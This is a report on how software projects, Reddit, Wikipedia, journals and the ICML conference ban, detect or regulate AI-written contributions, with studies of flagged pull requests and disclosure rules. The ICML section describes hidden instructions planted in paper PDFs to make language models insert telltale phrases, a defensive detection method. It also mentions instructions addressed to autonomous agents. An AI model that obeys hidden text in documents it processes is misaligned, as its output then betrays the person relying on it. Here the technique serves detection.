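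The developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, keep their own copy of Zig, and Willison (2026) reported that they had made Bun compile four times as fast by changing it. They said they didn't plan to offer the improvement to Zig because of the ban, but a core Zig contributor explained that the project wouldn't have accepted the patch anyway. The change made the compiler analyse code in parallel, which Zig's developers have long planned to do themselves, but it affects the design of the language. So the ban doesn't seem to have kept out a patch Zig would have merged. It may still have harmed the project, because programmers who can't offer their work have less reason to discuss it with the team before they start.

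Cro's argument applies less well to a one-time fix. Suppose an accountant finds that a library rounds some amounts incorrectly, has a model write a four-line repair, tests it and never intends to contribute again. The accountant's promise as a contributor is then irrelevant. The poker argument is a reason for the maintainers not to spend time coaching the accountant, but it gives them no reason to refuse a fix that takes two minutes to check. They would gain just as little in the long run from a handwritten fix.

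The accountant could also report the bug and leave the repair to the project. Another Ziggit user had concluded from watching Zig's developers that reporting a simple bug works better than sending a simple pull request. The team notices a report sooner and doesn't have to decide whether to trust a stranger's code. For small repairs, a report gives the project most of the benefit without any question about who wrote the fix. Reporting works less well when the repair took days of investigation, because the maintainers would have to repeat the work.

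### Understanding as the goal of mathematics

A bug fix only needs to make the program work, but a correct proof may still fail to give mathematicians what they wanted from it. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration that he had signed with 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object to AI companies treating those problems as a benchmark.

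The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, until a graduate student could learn it from a textbook. Solutions were valuable mainly as a measurable proxy for the understanding that mathematicians wanted. An AI company can now get the solution without the understanding. The medallists fear that if such results arrive faster than people can absorb them, mathematicians will have many more true statements and fewer new ideas. The AI's ideas will never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject.

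More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, objected in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians have accepted proofs that rely on computers, and the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. He writes that it may take a "village" of mathematicians to interpret an AI's proof, but that this was already true of some human proofs.

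Nguyen's examples show that mathematicians can cope with proofs too long for one reader. But people produced those proofs over decades, and their colleagues could question them along the way. In August OpenAI released ten AI-generated results over a single weekend. If specialists need a year to digest each one, the number of results matters at least as much as their length. A journal might therefore be choosier about which proofs it sends to referees, but the same reasoning would apply to a human team that worked as fast.

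An editor who cares about understanding can also ask for an explanation in the paper. Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026), in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, suggest that journals might require human descriptions of the central arguments when automated tools produced them. A paper consisting only of 73,000 lines of Lean would not meet that requirement, because the code establishes that a theorem is true without helping most readers see why. But a model might write a very clear explanation. If the goal is for readers to understand, a journal should judge that explanation by how much it teaches them, which is again a judgment of content.

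Working on a problem also teaches the person who attempts it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He didn't prove it, but he learned a lot. He began by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are always 6. He found that, for any power *n*, repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers leads to the constant *n*! (*n* factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*).

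Gowers didn't know that Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. So a problem can teach someone even after it has been solved, as long as they don't look up the answer. This is reassuring for education, but less so for doctoral students, who need a new result and may find that a model has already produced it. Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), by András Juhász of Oxford, argues that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. That seems right, at least for journals, because rejecting a correct AI proof wouldn't make the problem open again and would only make the solution harder to find.

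### Credit for proofs

Mathematicians also disagree about whose name should go on an AI-generated proof. The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves credit and responsibility for humans. But OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem lists "OpenAI" as the only author, and Anthropic's paper on VP ≠ VNP lists no human author. When a blogger named the researchers who had prompted OpenAI's model and checked the proof, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck objected that the whole company had made the result possible.

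Every way of naming authors leaves something out. Naming a model as the author of a proof might accurately show where the ideas came from, but a model can't take responsibility if the proof is wrong. A company can take responsibility, but readers can't tell from its name which person understands the argument. Listing human authors gives readers people to question, but may credit those people with ideas they didn't have.

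Some mathematicians refused to sign the Leiden Declaration because they thought an AI system that produces a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. Michael Harris, who helped draft it, replied in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* (2026) that reserving authorship for humans is a political statement and doesn't follow logically from what an author is. He explains in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational really* (2026) that he means "political" in Aristotle's sense of concerning the common good. On this view, mathematicians are choosing what sort of community they want, and another field could reasonably choose differently.

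The declaration's drafters also complain that models draw on published mathematics without properly citing it. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that the complaint risks putting individual credit above progress in the field, since proven mathematics belongs to all humanity. But citations also let a referee see which part of a proof is new, and let a reader trace an idea to a fuller explanation. Howlett (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that some mathematicians were unhappy with how OpenAI had handled its ten August results. An editor can treat missing citations like any other defect and send the paper back until the authors add them.

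None of this is a reason to reject a correct and properly cited proof. A journal that follows COPE would have to turn down a paper whose only listed author is an AI model, but it could publish the same proof if a mathematician checked it and agreed to answer for it. Calling that mathematician the author might give them too much credit. Ananth and Sahai dealt with this by signing their paper and stating what the model contributed. When the human contributed even less, a journal could adopt Hadsell et al.'s idea of a human sponsor and print "sponsor" beside the name, so that the person takes responsibility without claiming to have found the proof.

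## Bans on AI-written work and how they are enforced

Some gatekeepers refuse AI-written work even when a person is willing to take responsibility for it. Their bans differ in what they cover and in how much evidence a maintainer or moderator needs to enforce them.

### Bans in software projects

Gentoo's council unanimously approved its ban on 14 April 2024. *AI policy approved* (Górny, 2024) gives the full wording, which forbids any content "created with the assistance of" natural-language AI tools. The proposal on Gentoo's mailing list applied the ban to code, documentation, messages, bug reports and ebuilds, the scripts that tell Gentoo how to build a program. It excluded the programs that ebuilds build, because other people write them. Gentoo can therefore distribute the Linux kernel, whose developers accept AI-assisted code, while refusing an AI-assisted script for installing it.

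Read literally, Gentoo's ban might even cover a fix that someone wrote by hand after asking a chatbot what an error message meant. Someone later suggested better wording on Gentoo's mailing list and asked for a definition of acceptable uses. The council can reconsider the ban if someone makes a case for a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns, but a more capable model would address only the quality concerns.

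NetBSD added its ban to an older rule for developers who can change its code directly. Under that rule, anyone committing another person's code must check its licence and confirm with the author that none of it was copied (*Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website*, 2024). A model can't give that assurance, so NetBSD presumes that model-written code is tainted. Developers can apply this presumption to code they know a model wrote, but it doesn't help them identify such code.

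Zig bans the use of language models to write issues, pull requests and comments, or to translate comments. But its rules, as Willison quoted them in April 2026, let people post in their native language and leave readers to translate. A programmer who writes only Portuguese can still take part, and the maintainers have the original text if a translation looks wrong. Zig's *Code of Conduct* puts two of the foundation's paid staff, Andrew Kelley and Loris Cro, in charge of enforcement.

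A Mastodon post by campuscodi reports that Zig has extended its ban to vulnerability research done with AI. At curl, where almost every security report now involves AI, a similar rule would also exclude reports of real vulnerabilities.

Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind a widely used set of copyright licences, refuses AI-generated code and content in its software projects "until further notice". According to *Avoiding generative AI development tools* (2025), its technology team decided that the tools' benefits did not outweigh their drawbacks.

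Codeberg, a nonprofit that hosts free software, including Zig, applies its ban to whole projects. Its members voted on the ban in July 2026. Codeberg's *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* reports 358 votes in favour, 144 against and 14 abstentions, with about half the active members voting. The ban covers "vibe-coded projects", which It's FOSS's *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI* describes as projects that mostly consist of AI-generated code. A handwritten project on Codeberg could presumably still accept an occasional AI patch. Deciding whether AI wrote most of a project would be difficult, because the traces coding agents leave show that someone used an agent but not how much of the code it wrote.

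Another code host, SourceHut (2026), announced in August that it would change its terms of service after discussing with its users whether to limit or prohibit language models.

The programmer Armin Ronacher objects to Codeberg's ban because he thinks a host should be predictable and reasonably neutral about the software it carries. He also thinks that language models, used well, could help open-source developers take power back from large companies. His point about neutrality is persuasive, since a host doesn't have to review the code it stores and so can't justify a ban by the work of reviewing, as a maintainer can. According to It's FOSS, Codeberg's reasons were server strain from AI crawlers, rising hardware costs and declining trust between contributors. Removing vibe-coded projects wouldn't stop AI companies' crawlers from visiting the rest. The ban makes more sense as a decision by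 the association's members about what they want to support.

### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written by ChatGPT in December 2022, within a week of the chatbot's release. Its volunteer moderators said the answers were too often wrong, usually looked plausible and took almost no effort to produce. Users had posted thousands of them, and finding the errors took some expertise. Moderators deleted posts they judged to be AI-written and suspended the people who posted them.

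At the end of May 2023 the company that runs the site told moderators to stop nearly all enforcement of the ban. It said that detectors were wrong too often and that moderators were suspending legitimate contributors. The moderators replied that they didn't rely on detectors alone, and that the company's private instructions were stricter than the version it had published. On 5 June many of them went on strike. They stopped handling reported posts, and volunteers switched off an anti-spam program. More than a thousand people signed an open letter in support.

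The strike ended in early August with an agreement that let moderators act on certain signs of AI writing. The ban had stayed in force throughout, so the dispute was over how much proof moderators needed to enforce it. The company had a point about detectors, which were poor in 2023. But requiring proof that moderators can almost never provide has nearly the same effect as repealing the ban.

Wikipedia's English edition has been more specific about evidence. Since August 2025 it has had a *speedy deletion* rule for AI-generated pages that nobody reviewed. Speedy deletion lets an administrator remove a page without the usual discussion, which lasts at least a week. The rule accepts three kinds of evidence:

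- text addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article"
- references to works that don't exist, where an ordinary mistake is an implausible explanation
- nonsensical citations, such as a paper on beetles cited in an article about computing

Subtler signs, such as a promotional tone, aren't enough. All three kinds of evidence point to carelessness, since anyone who had read the page or looked up its sources would have noticed the problem. The page would need to be rewritten or removed even if a person had written it. The rule can therefore work without an AI detector, but it misses AI-written pages that someone has tidied up.

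In March 2026, English Wikipedia went further and prohibited editors from using language models to write or rewrite article content. Editors may still use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, or to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, provided they check the result. Under the guideline, an editor's style alone isn't grounds for punishment, because some people naturally write like a language model.

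### The r/opensource ban

Reddit lets its communities set their own rules on AI (*AI Rules?*, 2024), whereas some other platforms have one rule for everyone. On 24 October 2026 a moderator of r/opensource, Reddit's general forum for open-source software, announced one of the broadest bans so far. It excludes any project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI". Because the last condition covers a program's purpose, the ban would also exclude a handwritten tool for running language models. The moderator's reason was that today's AI is "incongruent to this open source community" (Velasco, 2026, *Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English*).

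The announcement also set conditions that apply whether or not a project involves AI. *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a project must be at least a year old and actively maintained, with an existing community and roughly three or more contributors. The person posting needs a Reddit account at least a year old and a significant history on the site. Registered nonprofits can get approval in advance to skip these minimums. Anyone else who asks for an exception after trying to post gets a permanent ban. The moderator linked that rule to an estimated 20 such requests a day.

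These conditions are much easier to check than AI use, and they would exclude most programs generated over a weekend. But one developer told the forum that a package they had maintained for nine years, with no AI in it and more than 300 stars on GitHub, no longer qualified because it had only one contributor. New projects also can't use the forum to find collaborators.

Moderators enforce the AI ban at their own discretion. When someone asked how they would distinguish a vibe-coded project from one whose developer used a model to look for bugs, the moderator replied that there was "no 'objective' way". People who don't speak English were told to find another community because moderators "cannot distinguish between AI-written and AI-translated". Asking for the original text alongside the translation would have helped, and Zig avoids the problem altogether by letting people post in their own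 language.

Another moderator, Dan Brown, had learned of the changes only from moderation notifications and publicly disagreed with the language rule. *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that by 26 October he was leaving the team, citing stress and the escalating dispute. The same day, the first moderator promised adjustments and suggested that incidental uses such as automatic captions might be allowed. The moderator also said that Linux, which commenters had asked about because Linus Torvalds uses AI, would remain welcome. That exception is sensible, but small projects whose developers use AI in the same way have no such assurance.

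### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how maintainers turn away suspected AI work. Maintainers often rename or label a pull request they consider slop, so the researchers searched 10,000 popular, long-running GitHub projects for titles containing "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam", and for labels such as "ai-spam" and "rejected ai". One researcher read all 1,959 matches and removed 173 that were about something else, leaving 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects.

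The earliest dated from July 2024, and there were only a few a month until September 2025, when the number reached 13. It rose to 62 in January 2026, peaked at 342 in May, and stayed above 320 in June and July, when the data end. Raskin and colleagues caution that some of the rise may reflect the spread of the word "slop". A maintainer who closed the same kind of request in 2024 might have called it spam or not labeled it.

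The median flagged pull request had one commit and changed two files, the same as in a study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools. The flagged requests came from 1,074 accounts. At least half of these accounts sent only one, though one sent 52.

Of the 1,786 requests, 97.9% were closed without a merge, half of them within about six and a half hours. Maintainers closed about 90% of these themselves. Eleven requests were merged and 27 were still open. The closure rate is weak evidence of the quality of AI-written code, because people usually call a request slop as part of rejecting it. The speed is more informative, since it suggests that maintainers seldom spend days arguing over these requests.

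Seven requests disappeared from GitHub before the researchers could read the discussions. Contributors disclosed AI use from the start in 13.9% of the remaining 1,779 requests, and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. People may have written some of the other 84.5% without AI, so the lack of disclosure doesn't show that they concealed it. Projects may also be less likely to call a request slop if the contributor is open about using AI, and such requests would then be missing from the sample.

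Only 4.1% of authors protested, which Raskin and colleagues take as some evidence that maintainers didn't often mislabel inexperienced people's work. The evidence is weak, because a beginner whose first request is closed within hours and labelled slop may leave without protesting.

The researchers also recorded why maintainers flagged or closed each request. The table shows the most common reasons. A request can have more than one reason, and the last column leaves out the two projects with the most flagged requests.

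| Maintainer's reason | Requests | Without the two largest projects |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes didn't make sense | 122 | 99 |
| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | 79 |
| Change had no value | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicate of an open request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
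| Didn't fix the problem | 64 | 56 |

According to the paper's summary, most requests were closed or flagged without a reason, but 439 is only about a quarter of them. Maintainers may have been tired of explaining, had a policy of not replying, or discussed the requests privately.

About two-thirds of the reasons maintainers stated concerned the change itself or ordinary contribution rules. A maintainer could have given these reasons without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the code. Some are easy to verify, such as a failed build or a duplicate, while others, such as a change having no value, depend on the maintainer's knowledge of the project. About a quarter of the stated reasons depended on AI use. These included the 141 policy violations, but many of those policies were not bans. Some projects allow AI but require disclosure or a description written by a person.

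A maintainer's stated reason for rejecting a contribution may not be the real one. A maintainer who suspects AI may look for a fault, such as a failed test, and cite that instead because it is harder to dispute than a hunch. Another may see several faults but write only that the pull request looks AI-generated.

About 6% of the closed requests were closed by programs. One project's program tells contributors that their request looks AI-generated and asks any human who has tested the change to add a screenshot or video. Another project, Electron, invites contributors to resubmit if they think the closure was a mistake. These messages give wrongly suspected contributors a way to respond other than protesting.

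About 42% of the flagged requests came from two projects. Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454, and click, a Python library for building command-line programs, had 291. Some requests to Transformers were closed under a rule against AI in first contributions, while click refuses all AI-generated work. Ronacher, who objects to Codeberg's ban, originally wrote click.

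Nobody checked the true origin of any flagged request, so the study can't show how often maintainers were right. The search also missed projects that use different words or close such requests without labelling them. The 76 projects found, less than 1% of those searched, are therefore a minimum.

### How ICML caught AI-written reviews

The machine learning conference ICML had much stronger evidence when it enforced a ban in 2026. The ban applied to peer reviewers, many of whom had also submitted papers. ICML assigned reviewers to one of two policies. The strict policy prohibited any use of language models in reviewing, and the permissive one allowed limited uses, such as help with understanding a paper. ICML did not assign anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy to the strict one, so the reviewers under the ban had agreed to it.

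The organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF for any language model to include two particular phrases in the review. A person reading the paper wouldn't see the instruction, but a reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in its answer would probably submit the two phrases.

For each paper, the organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of about 170,000. That allows more than 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer would be extremely unlikely to use the right pair by chance. Some phrases are more natural in a review than others, which makes the exact chance harder to calculate, but it should still be far lower than the error rate of any detector that judges style. People also checked every flagged review.

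The organisers found 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They rejected 497 papers that these reviewers had submitted to the conference. The evidence that a model had produced text in the reviews was very strong, but the penalty also fell on co-authors who may have known nothing about it. The count of 506 reviewers is a minimum, because the test would have missed anyone who typed their own summary of a paper into a chatbot, or who noticed the phrases and deleted them.

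This method works because the reviewer has to read a file that the organisers control. A journal editor cannot use it on a finished paper, because any AI use happened before the paper arrived. A software project could put a similar instruction in its contribution guide, which might expose an agent that reads the guide and submits work unsupervised. It would not detect a programmer who pastes only a function into a chatbot.

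### Whether bans work

A ban might reduce the time maintainers spend on each useful contribution, reduce the number of faults that get into the software, or keep more beginners involved. Measuring its effect would require comparing how projects changed after adopting a ban with how similar projects without one changed over the same period, because changes in AI tools affect both groups. If curl had banned AI-assisted reports in early 2026 and many people had ignored the ban, its maintainers might have credited the ban for that spring's improvement in reports, which came mostly from better tools.

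No study of this kind seems to have been published for any of the bans described here. Raskin and colleagues call for research on whether maintainers' responses to slop work. Their own data can't answer the question, because they include only requests that someone sent and a maintainer flagged, and a ban's main benefit may be that it deters people from sending requests.

Counting how many contributors admit to using AI would be a misleading way to measure a ban's effect. Suppose a project receives 100 AI-written requests a month, and contributors disclose the AI use in 40 of them. After a ban, it receives 70, all undisclosed. Admitted AI use has fallen by 100% and actual use by 30%. The remaining 70 may also take longer to review, because the maintainers no longer know which requests need extra checking.

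People who defend bans often accept that the bans can't be enforced reliably. In a discussion on the Software Freedom Conservancy's social media site, one participant pointed out that a project also can't rule out that a developer copied code from an employer or disguised a backdoor as a mistake. Hardly anyone would conclude that projects should therefore permit stolen code. Instead, communities state what they expect, trust most people to comply, and guard against the worst consequences.

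A ban can reduce the amount of AI work even if nobody detects a breach. If 60 of 100 AI-written pull requests come from people who would respect a ban, only 40 will still arrive. The ban also reduces arguments, because a maintainer can close an obvious case with a link to the policy instead of writing a technical review. And if a contributor is caught hiding AI use, the maintainers have a clear reason to block them and recheck their earlier work.

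However, people who respect a ban are probably more careful than those who ignore it. If half of the 60 requests stopped by the ban were good, but only a tenth of the 40 that still arrived were, the ban would stop 30 good requests and let in 36 bad ones. It would also stop 30 bad requests, which may be worth the loss to an overwhelmed team. But the AI-written work that still arrived would be worse on average than before the ban, and harder to recognise.

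The comparison with stolen code is also weaker than it looks. Almost everyone agrees that contributors shouldn't submit code they have no right to, so most people would comply even without a written rule. By contrast, many programmers see nothing wrong with using AI and use it every day. Bans also have little effect on people who never read them. Most flagged pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' study came from accounts that sent only one or two, so blocking these contributors after the first offence achieves little. A notice on the form for opening a pull request would probably reach more of them than a paragraph in a long contribution guide.

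How useful a ban is when some contributors evade it depends on its purpose. If a project wants fewer submissions to review, every person who complies helps a little. The same is true if it wants to limit the amount of code with uncertain ownership, although one undetected module could cause a serious legal problem. But a site that promises readers work written only by people can't keep that promise by relying on contributors' honesty and moderators' ability to recognise AI prose.

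## Permission with disclosure and a responsible human

Most software projects that have a written rule on AI allow contributors to use it. They usually add conditions, such as telling reviewers about it, understanding the work and taking responsibility for it. Under these rules, a maintainer who learns that AI wrote a contribution may check it differently but doesn't have to reject it.

### What projects require

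Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (*We Permit the Use of AI, but …*, 2026) searched 2,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub and found AI policies in 245. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Apache Software Foundation, and classified all 281 by hand. Hora and Robbes had already studied 118 policies from 1,000 projects in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026).

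| What the policy does | 281 policies | Earlier 118 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code | 83.3% | 78% |
| Forbids it (earlier study: discourages it) | 14.9% | 22% |
| Requires a person to be closely involved | 67.3% | 74% |
| Requires disclosure | 48.8% | 51% |
| Makes the contributor accountable | 43.4% | Not counted |

Hora and colleagues see no sign here that projects are becoming more restrictive. They may be right, but the two studies are hard to compare. The earlier one counted policies that merely discourage AI together with bans. It also put 51% of policies in its most favourable category, "AI is welcome", while the later one put 7.1% in "encouraged". The later study also searched instruction files written for coding agents, and such files are probably more common in projects whose developers use agents.

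Permission with conditions is the most common written rule. However, the researchers found a policy in only about 12% of the 2,000 popular projects, so contributors to most projects will find no rule.

Two other surveys found a similar pattern. *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, by RedMonk, a firm that studies the software industry, found 72 formal policies among nearly 90 organisations. Most permitted AI with conditions, and complete bans were concentrated in low-level system software. RedMonk acknowledges that readers suggested some of the organisations, so the sample isn't representative.

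*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) sorts 67 projects by the reasoning behind their rules on AI as of February 2026. In 40 projects, maintainers accepted AI work under special conditions, though 43% of these projects also refused some kinds of it, such as pull requests written entirely by AI. In another 14, maintainers mainly wanted to keep AI work out. The other 13 relied on their ordinary quality standards, which is the closest of the three approaches to judging by content. One of these was curl, where contributors have the same duties whether or not they use AI.

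Projects that require disclosure ask for different details. Of the 122 specific requirements that Hora and colleagues counted, 56 were for a description of how the contributor used AI, 40 for the name of the tool and 16 for the extent of its use. Some projects require disclosure only of "significant" use, without defining it. The developers of Kornia, a computer vision library, ask contributors to label their work as human-written, AI-assisted or AI-generated, and promise not to punish anyone over the unclear boundary between the last two. Thirteen policies state that contributors don't have to disclose anything.

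Projects are stricter about conversation than about code. Seventy-eight of the 281 policies forbid AI in comments, discussions and reviews, and half as many permit it. One likely reason is that maintainers use conversation to find out whether a contributor understands the code.

Many policies also contain measures against AI slop. Hora and colleagues counted 188, of ten kinds:

| Measure | Policies |
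|---|---|
| Close pull requests with little or no review | 91 |
| Ban or block users | 39 |
| Refuse autonomous agents | 26 |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 |
| Give instructions to agents | 4 |
| Label suspect pull requests | 4 |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 |
| Denounce offenders publicly | 3 |

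Only 26 policies, or about 9%, explicitly refuse autonomous agents, but two-thirds require a person to review and understand the work, which also excludes autonomous submissions. The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, directly tell any agent working without human oversight to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. This works only if the agent reads and obeys the instruction.

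### The Linux kernel's rules

At their 2025 summit, the maintainers of the Linux kernel agreed that a person must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated patches were unwelcome and that contributors should disclose their tools. The resulting document came out with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

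A companion document in the Linux kernel documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, sets out what contributors should disclose. They should name the tools they used, identify the affected parts and explain how they tested the result. If a few short prompts produced most of the code, they should include the prompts. They must also disclose AI code that they later cleaned up by hand and change descriptions that a tool translated from another language. They don't have to mention spelling corrections, autocompletion or automatic reformatting.

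Contributors must understand and "be able to defend everything" they submit. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* adds that the person who signs a patch must review all the AI-generated code in it. An AI assistant may not send anything itself. If it finds a bug that isn't trivial, it must try to reproduce the bug, then write and test a fix, and report anything it couldn't do.

Maintainers may reject work without a detailed review if the contributor can't defend it. They also have wide discretion over work that follows every rule, and may treat it like any other patch, ask for extra tests, review it after human-written patches or reject it outright. A contributor who discloses AI use therefore risks a longer wait or a refusal, even if the work is good.

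Until October 2026, contributors also had to add an "Assisted-by" tag to each AI-assisted change, originally with the name and version of the model. In July, Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, circulated a patch called *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, which shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" because naming products gave their makers free advertising. He noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting patches.

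Some developers wanted to drop the tag. Vlastimil Babka argued that it could not be enforced, because contributors could deny using AI and nobody could prove otherwise, so the rule penalised people who told the truth. Laurent Pinchart replied that concealment also carries a risk, because maintainers will demand more from someone they think has deceived them. Stoakes (2026) replied to both in the same mailing-list thread, agreeing with Pinchart but expecting that newcomers would eventually start with no trust and have to earn it.

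Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the Linux kernel's most senior maintainers, wanted to keep the LLM attribution tag so he would know to review a patch as AI work. Koolstra (2026), in the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, quotes him as already finding it useful for many patches. Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind about keeping the tag by October.

By then the developers knew that about 10% of the 18,533 changes made for Linux 7.3 had the tag, but they believed that AI use was much more common, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Some contributors left the tag out deliberately, and many didn't know about it. The kernel's main guide to submitting patches hadn't mentioned the requirement until Corbet proposed adding it. Maintainers decided to drop the tag at their summit on 8 October, and by November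 the documentation no longer mentioned it.

Linux's general guidelines still call for openness about tools, so the headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) overstates the change. According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a patch was made but would rather read it in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. That way, the information reaches the reviewer without becoming part of the code's permanent history. Similarly, Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, requires disclosure but forbids "assisted-by" tags, according to another message in the July thread.

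LPAR objects that if defects appear later, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused them. A permanent record would also help to establish which parts of the kernel have a human author and can therefore be copyrighted. These are good reasons to want a complete record, but a tag that many contributors omit can't provide one. In any later comparison of defects in tagged and untagged code, the untagged group would include a lot of AI work.

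Torvalds opposes any rule against particular tools and expects contributors to understand what they are doing. The same month, he submitted patches that Claude Code had written under his direction to fix a slowdown that occurs when many processors read the same file. Reviewers found a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations, and Torvalds handed further development to a colleague who had worked on the problem before. He had disclosed his use of AI and nobody doubted his competence, but the patches still needed a thorough review.

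### LLVM's rules

LLVM is a collection of tools for building compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions a computer can run. Its developers adopted an AI policy after what LLVM called an increase in "nuisance contributions" during 2025.

LLVM requires contributors to read and review all AI-generated code or text before asking anyone else to do so. Contributors are always considered the authors, are fully accountable for their work, and must be able to answer questions about it during review. They must also label work that contains a substantial amount of AI output. The label is meant to help reviewers, not to track which parts of the code AI wrote. The same rules apply to design proposals, bug reports and comments.

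LLVM bars agents from acting in its online spaces without a person's approval, and forbids AI fixes for "good first issues". Its project council approved one exception, for a program that uses language models to maintain certain build files. The exception seems sensible, because maintainers chose this agent and know its task, unlike when a stranger's agent arrives uninvited.

Under LLVM's "golden rule", a contribution must be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. Its developers call work that fails this test *extractive*, a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. A patch can pass or fail whether a person or an AI wrote it. As an example of good practice, LLVM points to a pull request that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a change to a compiler preserves the meaning of programs.

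A maintainer who thinks a contribution breaks the policy posts a standard reply asking why the contribution is valuable enough to review. The contributor can respond by making the change smaller, simpler or more useful. Otherwise, maintainers can label it "extractive" and ask moderators to lock the discussion. A wrongly suspected author can therefore save a pull request without proving who wrote it. However, the standard reply mentions "tool-generated content" and may feel like an accusation.

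Kernel maintainers have no such standard reply. They can reject work its author can't defend, but Stoakes described being second-guessed "enormously" after dismissing suspected slop. A standard reply that the whole project has agreed on would make such decisions easier to justify.

Projects copy rules from one another. LLVM took some of its text from a proposal for Fedora, a version of Linux. KiCad, a program for designing circuit boards, has a *Tool-Generated Content Policy* that combines a list of options much like the kernel's with LLVM's golden rule and standard reply. A clause's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it works, since many projects may have adopted it without testing it.

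### What journals require and what authors disclose

Journals have similar rules. COPE, which does not recognise AI tools as authors, tells authors who use AI for writing, images or data to name the tool and explain how they used it. The ICMJE asks for this information in the cover letter and the paper. *Science* banned AI-generated text in January 2023 but replaced the ban that November with a rule requiring authors to disclose their use of AI and provide their prompts.

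Publishers differ on which uses of AI must be disclosed. Elsevier requires a disclosure statement at the end of the paper but exempts basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation. Springer Nature exempts AI copy-editing more generally, including changes to wording that improve readability and style. A biologist who has a model polish every paragraph would have to disclose this in an Elsevier journal but not in a Springer Nature one.

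Writing in the journal *PNAS*, He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed AI use. This share doesn't measure compliance with disclosure rules, because many of the other authors used no AI or used it in ways they didn't have to report. Their estimate mentioned earlier, of about 40 papers with signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it, is a closer measure, but it can't separate polishing that a journal exempts from writing that authors should have declared.

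The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which publishes several journals, required authors to disclose AI use when they submitted a paper. It also ran the AI detector Pangram on abstracts submitted between 2021 and 2024. Pangram flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024. Fewer than a quarter of the authors who appeared to have used AI had disclosed it. Pangram wrongly flags too few human texts for false positives to explain much of the gap.

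Even so, AACR's authors disclosed AI use far more often than He and Bu found in published papers. One reason may be that AACR asked them directly, whereas He and Bu could count only disclosures that appeared in print. The kernel's developers relied on contributors to find the rule in a separate document. A required question on the submission form would at least prevent people from breaking the rule out of ignorance.

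He and Bu also found that AI use had grown about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one. This suggests that disclosure rules don't discourage authors from using AI, but it doesn't count against the rules, because their purpose is to inform editors and readers.

### When disclosure helps reviewers

Disclosure can save work if it helps reviewers decide where to look. Suppose a project receives 100 changes, 40 of them AI-assisted. Ten of the AI-assisted changes and three of the others contain a serious fault that only an extra hour of testing would reveal. The maintainers have 40 hours for such tests. If they test every change labelled as AI-assisted and use any remaining hours on randomly chosen changes, the number of faults they find depends on which contributors disclose their use of AI.

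| AI-assisted changes with a label | Faults found, on average, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2 |
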